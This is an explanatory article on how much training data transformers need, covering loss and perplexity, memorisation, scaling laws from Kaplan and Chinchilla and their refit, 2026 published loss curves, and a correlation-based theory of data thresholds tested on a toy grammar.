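# How much data transformers need: sample size and what sequence models can learn

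## What a data requirement is and how it is measured

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, such as text, protein chains or sensor readings. Most large language models are transformers. Like other neural networks, a transformer learns from examples, and its data requirement is the amount of training data it needs to acquire a given ability. This amount depends on the ability, the network, the training method and the data themselves, so a figure such as a billion words means little unless the ability is stated.

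### What a transformer does with a sequence

A transformer reads a sequence as tokens. In English text a token is usually a word or a piece of one, in a protein it is one amino acid, and in a sensor recording it can be one time step. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of processing blocks. Dataset size, written D, is the number of tokens in the training data.

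Inside each block, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector. It compares the current token with each earlier one, turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the earlier tokens' vectors in those proportions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". At the word "it", attention puts most of its weight on "chicken" and "road", the two things "it" could refer to. The comparisons depend on adjustable numbers, the model's parameters, so the model has to learn in training how to weight earlier tokens. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size.

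The model is trained to predict the next token. After the last block, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, it gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after the text "So long and thanks for". The training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the true next token more probable, a procedure called gradient descent. It repeats this over the whole dataset, often many times. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token in the sequence. A sequence of 1,000 tokens therefore yields nearly 1,000 predictions to learn from.

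### Loss and perplexity

The loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. If "all" comes next in the example above, the loss is 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. If the next word is "that", to which the model gave a probability of only 0.08, the loss is 2.53 nats, or 3.64 bits. A model's loss on a text is the average loss over all the text's tokens, and a lower loss means the model predicted the text better.

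Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy language with three words, red, green and blue, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3, or a loss of 1.10 nats (1.58 bits). A second model gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. It predicts the four reds well and the blue badly, and its perplexity is 1.89, or a loss of 0.64 nats (0.92 bits).

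More data cannot drive the loss to zero on most real sequences. In text, for example, several words could reasonably begin the next sentence, and no amount of training lets the model predict with certainty which one the writer chose. The irreducible loss is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model.

Losses on different kinds of data are not comparable. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives the loss from random guessing for two models. It is 15.62 bits per token for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 with a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, and 4.86 bits per token for a model of antibody sequences with a vocabulary of 29 tokens. A loss of 4 bits would therefore be a large improvement over guessing for GPT-2 but a small one for the antibody model.

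### Memorisation and generalisation

A model can reach a low loss on its training data by storing the data, so researchers measure the loss on data held out of training. Jurafsky and Martin recommend two held-out sets, one for comparing versions during development and one for final testing. They advise using the final test set only once or very few times, because developers who keep checking it end up tuning the model to it. If test sentences get into the training data, the model gives them an artificially high probability and the measured loss is too low. When the dataset is small, a small test set may be unrepresentative by chance, but a larger one leaves fewer examples for training.

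Memorisation is the information a model holds about its particular training examples, and generalisation is what it has learned about the process that produced them. The two are easy to confuse from a model's output, since a model that correctly completes "2 to the power of 100 is" may have stored the answer or worked it out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates them by compression. It measures memorisation as the number of bits saved when an example is encoded using both the trained model and a reference model that captures the general distribution, compared with using the reference model alone.

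To measure how much a transformer can store, Morris and colleagues trained small ones on random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits. Random tokens have no pattern that generalises, so training loss can fall towards zero through memorisation, but held-out loss can never fall below 11 bits per token. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that figure, a model with a million parameters can store about 330,000 random tokens, or more tokens of ordinary text, which is more predictable. Many specialised datasets would fit entirely within a fairly small transformer. When the researchers trained models on real text, held-out loss began to improve only once the data exceeded the model's capacity.

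Models simpler than neural networks can also memorise their training data. One example is a model that counts four-word sequences in Shakespeare's works. The works contain 884,647 words, but about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences are possible. Jurafsky and Martin note that after "It cannot be" the model has only seven possible next words, and its output looks Shakespearean because it copies a line of *King John*.

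### Baselines and non-trivial structure

A falling held-out loss shows that a model has learned something, but what it has learned may be very simple. Simple predictors therefore serve as baselines. One uses only token frequencies, and another counts how often each token follows another. For numerical series, the usual baseline is a linear model, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent ones. A working definition of non-trivial structure is whatever lets a model reach a lower held-out loss than such baselines trained on the same data.

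Jurafsky and Martin trained three counting models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The table gives each model's perplexity, converted into a loss.

| What the model uses | Perplexity | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 962 | 6.87 | 9.91 |
| The previous word | 170 | 5.14 | 7.41 |
| The previous two words | 109 | 4.69 | 6.77 |

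Knowing the previous word cuts the loss by 1.73 nats, and knowing the one before it cuts another 0.45. A transformer trained on the same text could show a steep and handsome learning curve all the way down to 5.1 nats and still have learned nothing beyond adjacent pairs. (The comparison is fair only between models with the same vocabulary.)

Which baseline is hard to beat depends on how much context the models can use. Lotfi and colleagues compared versions of GPT-2 that could see only the last few tokens with counting models under the same restriction. Their figures are guaranteed upper bounds on the loss and include a penalty for model size, so they are higher than measured losses would be. With one previous token visible, counting had the better bound, at 10.5 bits against 11.1 for GPT-2. GPT-2 had the better bound with two tokens, at 9.0 bits against 15.3, and with four, at 7.9 against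 22.4. The counting model's bound at four tokens is worse than random guessing. A table of counts grows with each added token of context, while a transformer can reuse the same parameters. Simple methods are strongest on short-range structure, and a transformer may have little else to learn from a small dataset.

### Three meanings of "enough data"

People who ask how much data a transformer needs may want a guarantee, the amount at which one particular pattern becomes learnable, or the amount at which the model becomes worth using. These answers can differ by many orders of magnitude.

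Learning theory supplies the guarantee. It asks how many independent examples ensure that a model which fits them will also do well on new ones from the same source, whatever that source happens to be. This number is the sample complexity. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, derived it for a simplified transformer that reads T tokens and outputs a single label. Up to constants and a factor for the accuracy wanted, it grows as

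depth × N × log(T × N),

and they proved a nearly matching lower bound, so the formula cannot be much improved. For a six-layer model with ten million parameters that reads 1,000 tokens, the product exceeds one billion labelled sequences. That is a correct answer to a severe question. The guarantee has to hold for the most awkward data imaginable, and real sequences are much more orderly. The analysis also leaves aside whether gradient descent would find the fitting model at all.

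A single pattern can become learnable long before that. One example is the dependence of a word on the word ten places earlier. In a finite dataset, some words will seem to go together at that distance by chance, and this sampling noise shrinks only as one over the square root of D. A correlation half as strong therefore needs about four times as many tokens to stand out. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) build on this to define a data threshold for each context length, the dataset size below which a model cannot reliably use tokens that far back. To test it, they trained a separate transformer from scratch on each of many dataset sizes and measured the loss at each context length. In this sense, a transformer's data requirement is a series of numbers, and the same dataset can be large enough for learning one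 pattern but far too small for another.

No formula measures how useful a model is. Jurafsky and Martin warn that lower perplexity usually accompanies better speech recognition or translation but does not guarantee it, and that the sure test is to try the model in the application. A model that has learned little more than which words appear next to each other may be good enough for a spelling checker to rank "There are" above "Their are", but useless for answering questions. The source of the data matters as well as the amount. Counting models trained on Shakespeare and on the *Wall Street Journal* generate sentences with hardly a phrase in common, and neither would help much in predicting the other's text, no matter how much more text from its own source it was trained on.

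### Tokens, sequences and independent examples

Suppose a hospital has a million heart-rate readings, which might be one patient's recording of a million time steps or a thousand patients' recordings of a thousand steps each. D is one million in both cases, and cutting either dataset into non-overlapping windows of 100 steps gives 10,000 sequences. If the windows may overlap, the single long recording gives 999,901. But the sample size in patients is one for the first dataset and a thousand for the second.

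A model trained on the single recording may learn in great detail how one heart behaves, including hours-long patterns that a short recording could not contain, but it cannot learn how hearts differ. If the researcher randomly splits overlapping windows from this recording into training and test sets, nearly every test window will have a near-copy in the training data, and a model that has merely memorised will appear to generalise.

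Theorists face the same problem with text, because neighbouring tokens depend on each other. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) therefore counts each whole document as one example. Counting chunks of documents would give a larger sample, but chunks are not independent draws from the world's text, and a guarantee based on them covers only sequences resampled from the fixed collection. Lotfi and colleagues found a way to count every token, which raises the sample to 9 billion in one of their datasets but narrows the guarantee. It covers new continuations of contexts that occurred in the data, but not new contexts. In the hospital example, it would cover new readings from the same moments of the same patient's history.

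A published number therefore has to be read with its unit. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues count tokens. An earlier study of artificial languages by Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) counts whole sequences, and its model learns to predict only the last token of each. Yang and colleagues state their guarantee in independent labelled sequences. Whole sequences are usually called examples, written n, and a threshold of a million examples may amount to many millions of tokens.

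### The claim about small datasets

The claim at issue is that transformers learn little until their training data are very large, so small specialised datasets cannot support them. It is appealing because the best-known models are trained on so much data. Jurafsky and Martin, in a 2026 draft of their textbook, put the training data of large language models at trillions to tens of trillions of tokens, at least a million times the hospital's million readings. But those totals show how much data developers use for general-purpose models, not the least that a narrow task requires. The claim would be wrong if transformers trained from scratch on small datasets beat good baselines on held-out data from independent sources. If they did so only after pretraining, meaning earlier training on a large general dataset, the claim would be true of the architecture alone but wrong as practical advice.

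## How prediction error falls as the dataset grows

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes with the size of its training dataset. To draw one, researchers train a separate model on each amount of data and test them all on the same held-out set. If the curve has a regular shape, they can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to a few runs on small datasets and use it to forecast the result of a run on a large one, which takes far more compute. The standard formulas come from papers published in 2017, 2020 and 2022. Developers have since moved away from the training recipes in those papers, but people still use the papers' numbers when they argue about how much data a transformer needs.

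### Three regions of the learning curve

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They shuffled each training set and cut it into subsets that roughly doubled in size, starting from as little as 0.1% of the data. For each subset, they searched for the model size that did best on a fixed validation set. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time.

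The curves begin in a small-data region, where a model does no better than the best guess based on the overall frequencies of the possible outputs. For text, this would mean predicting each word in proportion to how common it is, regardless of context. In the power-law region that follows, each doubling of the dataset cuts the error by the same percentage. The curves finally flatten towards a floor because part of the data is unpredictable. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), a follow-up study, placed most large applications of its time in the power-law region.

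In that region the error is proportional to n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples and the exponent β sets the steepness. Most earlier theory had given an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Hestness and colleagues usually measured between 0.07 and 0.35, and the difference is enormous in practice:

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Earlier theory | 4 times as much |
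| 0.35 | Steep end of the measured range | 7 times as much |
| 0.128 | German-to-English translation | 225 times as much |
| 0.07 | Shallow end of the measured range | 20,000 times as much |

Better architectures lowered the whole curve but left its slope alone. Language had some of the shallowest slopes, which is why *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* estimated that language tasks would need the most additional data to reach their target accuracies. (The translation models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, so these exponents do not carry over to transformers automatically.)

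In the small-data region, the claim that transformers learn little from small datasets would be literally true. The exponent does not show where that region ends. The region can end at very different dataset sizes for two tasks with the same exponent, and a better architecture can make it end earlier.

### The 2020 formula and overfitting

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the curve for transformers at OpenAI, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They stopped each run when its held-out loss ceased to improve. For models so large that size was no constraint, the loss in nats followed

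L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

With a data exponent of 0.095, doubling the dataset lowers the loss by about 6%. A more general formula, with slightly different constants because it fits size and data together, covers a model with N parameters:

L = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

When the term with N is much larger than the term with D, the model is too small for its data and more tokens hardly help. When the term with D is larger, the model overfits, meaning it learns chance patterns in its training set that do not recur in new text. The amount of overfitting depends on the ratio N^0.74 / D, so a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data to keep overfitting at the same level.

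By the paper's estimate, a model with N parameters needs at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to keep its loss within about 2% of what unlimited data would give. For a model with ten million parameters, that is about 760 million tokens, more than most specialised datasets contain. Smaller datasets can still be used, because the loss rises gradually as the data shrinks. With 100 million tokens, the general formula gives the same model a loss of 3.65 nats, against 3.29 with unlimited data.

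The formula failed on the smallest dataset that Kaplan and colleagues tried, which had about 20 million tokens. One pass over the data took only 40 parameter updates, and overfitting set in very early. They suggested that a dataset this small might be in a different regime.

### The 2022 formula and its refit

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed budget of computation should divide it between a larger model and more data. At DeepMind they trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

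L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A / N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the loss added by limited training. The 2020 formula has no equivalent of E, so by that formula the loss would fall to zero with unlimited data and parameters, which is impossible for real text.

Every run in these experiments stopped before finishing one pass through its corpus, so D measures both how much text a model has seen and, in effect, how many updates it has received. The term B / D^β therefore combines the error from having little text with the error from stopping training early. Someone with a small dataset can avoid much of the second error by training on the same data again, up to a point.

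The constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the positions and colours of dots in one of the paper's charts, then fitted the same formula to them at the research institute Epoch AI. They got markedly different values:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
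| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

Rounding caused part of the problem. The 2022 paper printed β as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found the more exact value of 0.2849 in comments in the paper's source file. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13%. The larger problem was that the original fitting program stopped before reaching the best fit, which Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The early stop also explains why the team reported such narrow margins of error, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimate would have required about 600,000 training runs.

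The refit describes the 2022 experiments better, but it is imprecise in the part that matters for small datasets. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half of B itself. Besiroglu and colleagues also left five runs out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. All five were at the data-poor edge of the original experiments, with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar computation.

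### Twenty tokens per parameter

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. With the budget fixed, a model that is 1% larger has to make do with 1% fewer tokens. The best division is the one at which the gain from a slightly larger model exactly cancels the loss from slightly less data, which happens when

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Since α and β are nearly equal, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D should both grow roughly as the square root of the compute budget, so the ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this step by step. The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with one billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens, and one with a trillion parameters on 21.2 trillion.

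DeepMind's researchers tested the rule of 20 tokens per parameter against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. They used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The refitted formula attributes the improvement to the additional data. By its estimate, limited size adds 0.05 nats to Gopher's loss and limited data adds 0.13, while each adds about 0.08 to Chinchilla's, so Gopher was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With its original constants, the formula recommends around 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The figure of 20 came from the paper's two other methods, and the refit agrees with them.

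For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying each by about three. Hoffmann and colleagues partly attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which updates shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every run, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their length. Most of their models were also much smaller. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the two teams counted parameters differently. Hoffmann and colleagues included the tables that turn tokens into vectors, which are a large share of a small model, and Kaplan and colleagues left them out.

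*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. It is not a minimum data requirement. Many developers deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. For a dataset of one million tokens, the rule gives a model with 50,000 parameters, but this assumes a limit of 3 × 10¹¹ operations, which a laptop can perform in about a second. Nobody with a million tokens is limited to so little computation, so they don't have to trade model size against the amount of training data.

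*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026), a review of the field, classifies the 2020 and 2022 laws as describing training with effectively unlimited data and covers limited data separately.

### What the formulas give for a million tokens

The data term of the 2022 formula is 410.7/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens and β is 0.2849. For a million tokens, D^β is 51.2, so the term is 8.02 nats. The table repeats the calculation for larger datasets and for the refit. The last three columns give the lowest loss each formula allows at that dataset size, assuming unlimited model size.

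| Tokens | B / D^β, 2022 | B / D^β, refit | Lowest loss, 2022 | Lowest loss, refit | Lowest loss, 2020 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 8.02 | 13.32 | 9.71 | 15.13 | 5.43 |
| One billion | 1.12 | 1.06 | 2.81 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| One trillion | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1.85 | 1.90 | 1.46 |

Chinchilla's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave each of them the same probability would have a loss of 10.37 nats. At a million training tokens, the lowest loss the 2022 formula allows is 9.71 nats, or 10.27 with the rounded exponent. A model's limited size adds to this loss. With 24 million parameters it adds 1.28 nats, which raises the 9.71 to 10.99, worse than uniform guessing. The refit's 15.13 nats is absurd, because it corresponds to a perplexity of 3.7 million, over a hundred times the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

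A transformer can learn from a million tokens, although these numbers, taken literally, would mean that it learns nothing. The evidence comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated *Wall Street Journal* text that was for years a standard test for language models. Its usual training portion has about 929,000 words. Mikolov and Zweig reported in 2012 that a smoothed counting model using the previous four words had a test perplexity of 141, or 4.95 nats per word. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals reached 78.4 with an LSTM in 2014. In 2019 Dai, Yang and colleagues reached 54.5, or 4.00 nats, with Transformer-XL, a transformer with 24 million parameters trained only on the Penn Treebank.

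The Penn Treebank losses are per word, while the formula's are per token. An English word makes about 1.3 tokens, so the formula's 9.71 nats per token is roughly 12.6 per word, which widens the gap. The standard version of the Penn Treebank also makes the task easier, because it has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and replaces every number, and every word outside the vocabulary, with a placeholder. Placeholders make up less than a tenth of the text, so even if predicting the original word or number added another 15 nats each time, the transformer's loss would rise by no more than 1.5 nats per word, to 5.5 at most. That is still far below both the formula's prediction and the 9.21 nats of uniform guessing over the 10,000 words.

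The counting models in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook give a similar result at a larger size. The model that used the previous two words had a loss of 4.69 nats per word after training on 38 million words. For the same amount of text, about 50 million tokens, the 2022 formula and its refit predict a loss between 5.6 and 6.5 nats per word for a transformer of unlimited size, so if they were right, a table of word triples would beat any transformer trained on that much text.

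The formulas fail at a million tokens because nobody fitted them to datasets that small. The smallest dataset in the 2022 experiments had 5 billion tokens. Within the fitted range, very different pairs of B and β produce nearly the same curve because a larger B offsets a larger β, but far below that range they no longer offset each other. At a billion tokens the three formulas agree to within 0.07 nats, which is partly luck, since the 2020 study used different text and a different tokeniser. At a million tokens they differ by almost 10 nats, and the refit gives the least plausible prediction even though it fits the large runs best.

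Under a power law, error also rises without limit as the dataset shrinks, but a real model's error levels off because the model can always predict from word frequencies. This plateau is the small-data region that Hestness and colleagues described. The Penn Treebank models also trained on the same text many times, with heavy regularisation (deliberate noise and other restraints that discourage memorising), whereas the 2022 formula describes a single pass.

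Extrapolating the loss law below the range of its data does not reveal a data threshold. With the 2022 constants, the predicted loss first drops below uniform guessing at about 760,000 tokens, and with the refit it does so at 3.4 million. Neither number is a meaningful threshold, since models had already learned a great deal from the Penn Treebank at about a million tokens. Even within the range of the data, the loss is an average over every kind of pattern, so it can fall smoothly when each pattern has its own threshold.

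### Why the constants depend on the data

The values of E, B and β depend on the text and the tokeniser. Kaplan and colleagues expected a change of vocabulary to rescale the whole loss. Highly predictable text has a lower E, and text with little useful content per token should need more tokens for the same improvement. A 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, cited in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that with better data, the best use of a compute budget shifts towards larger models and fewer tokens per parameter. Results also depend on how researchers do the fitting. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed published scaling laws and traced conflicting conclusions, including those about tokens per parameter, to differences in the equation, the training setup and the optimisation method. The next section covers theories of what determines β for a given text.

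To measure how much the choice of text matters, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a later open model. The collections ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which draws on far more of the web and filters it with a trained classifier. They trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. Loss can't be used to compare models with different training data, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

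Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

A twelvefold saving in computation reduces the number of tokens by a factor of about 3.5 if the developer shrinks the model and the dataset in equal proportion. That is still a large difference between two datasets of equal D. The larger size of the newer collections probably explains little of the improvement, because a run of 10¹⁹ operations at 20 tokens per parameter uses about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has more than that.

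Patel and Han are cautious about extending their result to larger models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a very large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They note that frontier models train on up to 100 times more data than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, so strict filtering would leave too little text and force many repeats. They also think model research may have contributed most by making very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot capture. Their result is encouraging for small datasets, since small models gain most from careful selection. But the experiment tested selection from the open web, and someone with a few thousand protein sequences or patient records may have no larger pool to select from.

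### The loss curves of 2026

In late 2026 two leading developers published losses for their own models, which companies rarely do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the loss after pretraining as a shared measure of progress and gave losses for OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

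All of these values are far below the irreducible loss of 1.7 to 1.8 nats estimated in the 2022 experiments, because OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, which is more predictable than general text. The irreducible loss for that code is also unknown. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the difficulties that Pachocki's post acknowledges.

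The losses fell slowly for years and then quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, excluding an unreleased internal model, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Anthropic followed in December, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the Kaplan of the 2020 scaling law, published a loss curve for its Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes a curve that starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with a sharp drop for an unreleased model from November 2026. Only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company measures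 loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). Both curves fall over time, which makes it less likely that the recent drop is specific to OpenAI's test set.

More training data may be contributing to the acceleration, but the 2022 formula suggests that it cannot be the main cause. At 10 trillion tokens, the refit's data term is 0.037 nats, so even unlimited text of the same kind could lower the loss by no more than that. OpenAI's loss is now falling by four times that amount each year. This is only a rough check, because the constants for code will differ. Still, a power law implies diminishing returns, so the acceleration needs another explanation unless the amount of data has grown extremely fast.

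Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. More code would particularly help on OpenAI's test, which consists of code. According to the Chinese report, the loss also reflects model architecture and more efficient algorithms. Model size may also matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes the low loss of GPT-4.5, an exception during the slow years, to its size.

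Some of the pattern may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI switched tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. That change came well before February 2026, so it cannot explain a bend at that date. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small.

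Neither company's curve isolates the effect of dataset size. The horizontal axis is time, and model size, architecture, training method and the choice of text all changed from one release to the next. Raschka would like to see the OpenAI losses plotted against computation, but even that would not reveal the dataset size. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 paper, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That much computation could train a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens, or a 100-billion-parameter model on 170 trillion. To measure the effect of data alone, the companies would have to train the same kind of model on larger and larger samples of the same text, as Hestness and colleagues did in 2017.

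## Why longer-range patterns need more data

Scaling laws describe how fast a model's loss falls as its dataset grows, but not why it falls at that rate. One explanation is that a larger dataset lets a model use tokens further back in the sequence. The statistical link between two tokens usually weakens with the distance between them, and a model needs more data to distinguish a weak link from coincidence. A theory built on this idea predicts how many examples a transformer needs to start learning each pattern in an artificial language. It has also predicted the slope of the learning curve on two collections of English text.

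### Telling a correlation from chance

Suppose two words each make up 1% of a text. If they occurred independently, the second would appear ten tokens after the first at about one position in 10,000. Suppose it actually appears there 10% more often. A million tokens would then contain about 110 occurrences, compared with 100 expected by chance. But random counts vary by roughly their square root, here about 10, so a million tokens could easily contain 110 occurrences even if the words were independent. In 100 million tokens, the excess is about 1,000 and the random variation only about 100, so the link is clear.

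Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues apply this test to a whole vocabulary at once. For each distance k, they build a table with one entry for every ordered pair of tokens a and b:

C(a, b) = P(a, then b k tokens later) − P(a) × P(b)

An entry is zero if the two tokens are unrelated at that distance. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries. The researchers summarise it by its largest singular value, which measures the strongest overall pattern of association in the table and can involve many words at once. In English text, this number falls roughly as a power of the distance, k^(−β). (This β measures how fast correlations weaken. It is not the data exponent β of the scaling laws in the previous section.)

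The rest is algebra. The signal at distance k is proportional to k^(−β), and the sampling noise is proportional to 1/√D. The signal therefore rises above the noise when

D > constant × k^(2β)

The right-hand side is the data threshold for distance k. Solving for k gives the prediction horizon, which is the furthest distance that a model can use after training on D tokens. The horizon grows as D^(1/(2β)).

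In this argument, a detectable link between pairs of tokens is the minimum a model needs. The argument does not cover dependencies that appear only in combinations of three or more tokens, and a model may not make good use of a link even when it is detectable in the data. The noise calculation also depends on the pairs of tokens being independent, so the real noise in a single long document or recording can be larger than the estimate based on D.

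### A grammar with known thresholds

Nobody knows the true correlations of English, so Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, tested the argument on an artificial language whose correlations they could calculate. They used the Random Hierarchy Model, a toy grammar that builds sentences from the top down, much as a school grammar expands a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and then each phrase into words. Every level has v symbols. Each symbol has m possible expansions, each a string of s symbols from the level below, and the generator picks one at random. After L rounds, the bottom level is the sentence, which is all the learner sees. The expansion rules are also random, except that no two symbols can share an expansion.

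In the main example, v is 32, m is 8, s is 2 and L is 3, so a sentence has eight tokens. The grammar allows 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs of symbols at each level. If it allowed all of them, every string would be a sentence and there would be nothing to learn. The grammar can produce about 67 million different sentences. The transformer reads the first seven tokens and predicts the eighth.

The eighth token has the same parent symbol as the seventh, so those two are the most strongly correlated. It shares only a grandparent with the fifth and sixth tokens, and only a great-grandparent with the first four. Each extra generation divides the correlation by m, because the random choices on both branches blur the link. A correlation eight times weaker needs 64 times as many examples. If l is the height of the lowest common ancestor, the threshold is

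v × m^(2l−1) examples

This is also the number of combinations of choices that can produce a pair of tokens. The ancestor can take v values and expand in m ways, and each of the two branches has another m choices at every level below that.

| Height of common ancestor, l | Earlier tokens in use | Threshold in examples | Upper bound on loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 3.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 256 | 2.17 |
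| 2 | 3 | 16,384 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 1,048,576 | 0.54 |

The last column applies to a model that perfectly uses the tokens within its range. A fuller threshold formula divides by 1 − m/v^(s−1), which raises each threshold in this example by a third, to 341, 21,845 and about 1.4 million.

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on datasets of increasing size. The loss fell in steps, at roughly the predicted dataset sizes and to roughly the predicted levels, an agreement they call qualitative. When they trained models that could see only part of the sentence, the loss followed the same curve and then levelled off at the step that matched the models' context, so the extra data had helped only by letting the models use more distant tokens.

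Because improvement comes in steps, the learning curve from a small dataset can be misleading. For this language, performance improves little between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and the next large gain comes at around 16,000 to 22,000. A researcher who compared only the first two sizes might wrongly conclude that more data was useless.

### How a model gets by without seeing everything

A million examples is far fewer than a model would need if it only counted sequences, since it would have to see all 67 million eight-token sentences. The gap widens with one more level. The sentences then have 16 tokens, and counting would take about 10¹⁵ examples, while the threshold formula gives 67 million.

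The hidden symbols reduce the amount of data needed. If two pairs of tokens are expansions of the same symbol, they are synonyms, and swapping one for the other always leaves a valid sentence. Synonyms also have identical correlations with the rest of the sentence. A learner can therefore group pairs with matching correlations, replace each pair with a symbol for its group, and repeat the procedure on the resulting sentence, which is half as long.

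To check whether networks do this, Cagnetta and Wyart examined the internal vectors of convolutional networks, which slide the same small filter along the sequence. They changed the tokens beneath a hidden symbol, sometimes keeping the symbol and sometimes replacing it. Once the dataset passed the threshold for that level, the vectors hardly changed when the symbol stayed the same but still changed when the symbol did. The network had learned to represent the symbol largely regardless of which tokens expressed it.

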